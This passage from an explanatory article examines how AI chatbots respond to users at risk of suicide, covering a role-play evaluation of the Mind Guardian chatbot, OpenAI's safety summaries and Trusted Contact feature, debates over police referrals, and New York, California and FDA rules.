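The team tested the instructions in simulated conversations, revised them when GPT-4 departed from the procedure, and repeated the process. They also limited the length of each reply, which helps because someone in distress may not read a long answer. The procedure would make a chatbot less likely to offer sympathy and a phone number and then stop engaging. But the published steps do not mention asking whether the person has access to a means of suicide, and a promise to hold off from self-harm is not a safety plan.

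Twenty psychology professionals tested Mind Guardian by playing a person in crisis, then rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. Ease of use had the highest average rating, 6.33. Privacy and the user's ability to calm down after the chat tied for the lowest, 5.93.

The professionals found the chatbot pleasant and plausible, but they were acting, so their ratings can't show that it calms people who are suicidal. The researchers also didn't compare it with GPT-4 without the instructions, so the five steps may have had little to do with the professionals' approval. In the researchers' example of an opening message, the person states their despair plainly, and a chatbot that responds well to such a message may still miss despair that is only hinted at.

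Five of the 20 people's ratings seem to be missing from the published averages. The average of 20 whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 0.05, but one published average is 6.33. All the published averages are possible with 15 ratings.

Cui and colleagues reasonably chose role-play because an untested system might harm people at risk. They plan to test the chatbot with real users under an ethics committee's oversight. Until someone does, Moore and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for written instructions, because it compared language models' replies with and without clinical guidelines. The guidelines greatly improved the replies.

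### Notes that carry over between chats

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has used what OpenAI calls safety summaries to connect warning signs in one chat with requests in a later one. A separate model writes a short factual note about the warning signs, and ChatGPT can use it in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

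In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the changes increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. The company does not give a starting rate. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which suggests that the extra caution did not affect harmless chats.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes therefore contain errors, which could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a warning sign. Even an accurate note reduces privacy, because someone who starts a new chat may expect ChatGPT not to use what they said in the last one.

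### Banners, trusted contacts and the police

A crisis banner leaves it to the user to seek help, which may not be enough for someone too ashamed or frightened to call.

ChatGPT can now go further if the user has agreed in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept within a week. It works in four stages:

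1. An automated system detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact, encourages them to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation.
4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, text or in the app.

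The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes advice on having a difficult conversation, but no details or transcript of the chat. A similar system alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's.

The second stage may be the most valuable, because it gives the person a reason to speak and help starting the conversation. ChatGPT did not provide that for Sophie Rottenberg, who told it what she was hiding from everyone else. But she might never have nominated a contact. People who feel too ashamed to tell a friend are probably less likely to enrol, and those who do can remove the contact at any time.

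Human review should prevent many false alerts, but it takes time and staff. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a trusted contact, and 0.15% of those users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, reviewers would have 12,000 people to assess each week. At ten minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, or 50 full-time staff. If only one alarm in four were correct, OpenAI would need 200. The real workload may be much smaller because OpenAI alerts contacts only about serious concerns, but the example shows why people cannot check every alarm from a general-purpose chatbot.

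OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. Cerebral's patients once waited nine hours, but the company later cut the wait to ten minutes. An hour may be too long in an acute crisis.

Limiting what the message contains protects the user's privacy, but it also means the contact can't tell whether the user described a passing thought or a plan. If the alert is false, for example because the user was writing a novel, the user may have to reassure a frightened relative. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, which is a good reason to try the feature, but its announcement includes no evidence on whether the alerts help.

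No company seems to have called the police about a user's suicide risk. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer serious threats against other people to law enforcement but was not referring cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that contacted the police about suicide or connected a user directly with a human helper.

Clinicians must break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, which raises the question of whether an AI system should do the same. The case for it is strongest when someone is about to act. But some people already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear a forced hospital stay, and police visits can be especially dangerous for some minority groups. If users learned that a chatbot might call the police, some would stop telling it anything, and it would have fewer warning signs to detect. Connecting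 the person directly to a crisis counsellor, with their consent, would avoid much of this problem and come closer to a warm handoff.

### What the law and the FDA ask for

New York and California have made some of these measures compulsory for companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. As enacted, both require operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring the user to a crisis service. California also requires operators to publish their protocols, and Anthropic has published one for Claude. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in danger, if detectors missed fewer of them or if false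 alarms increased. Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity for detectors.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. The FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for that purpose. The committee mainly discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. Members warned that it might miss suicidal thoughts, and stressed human oversight and continued monitoring once people were using it. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. It also concerned products intended as treatment, whereas most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are using a general-purpose one.
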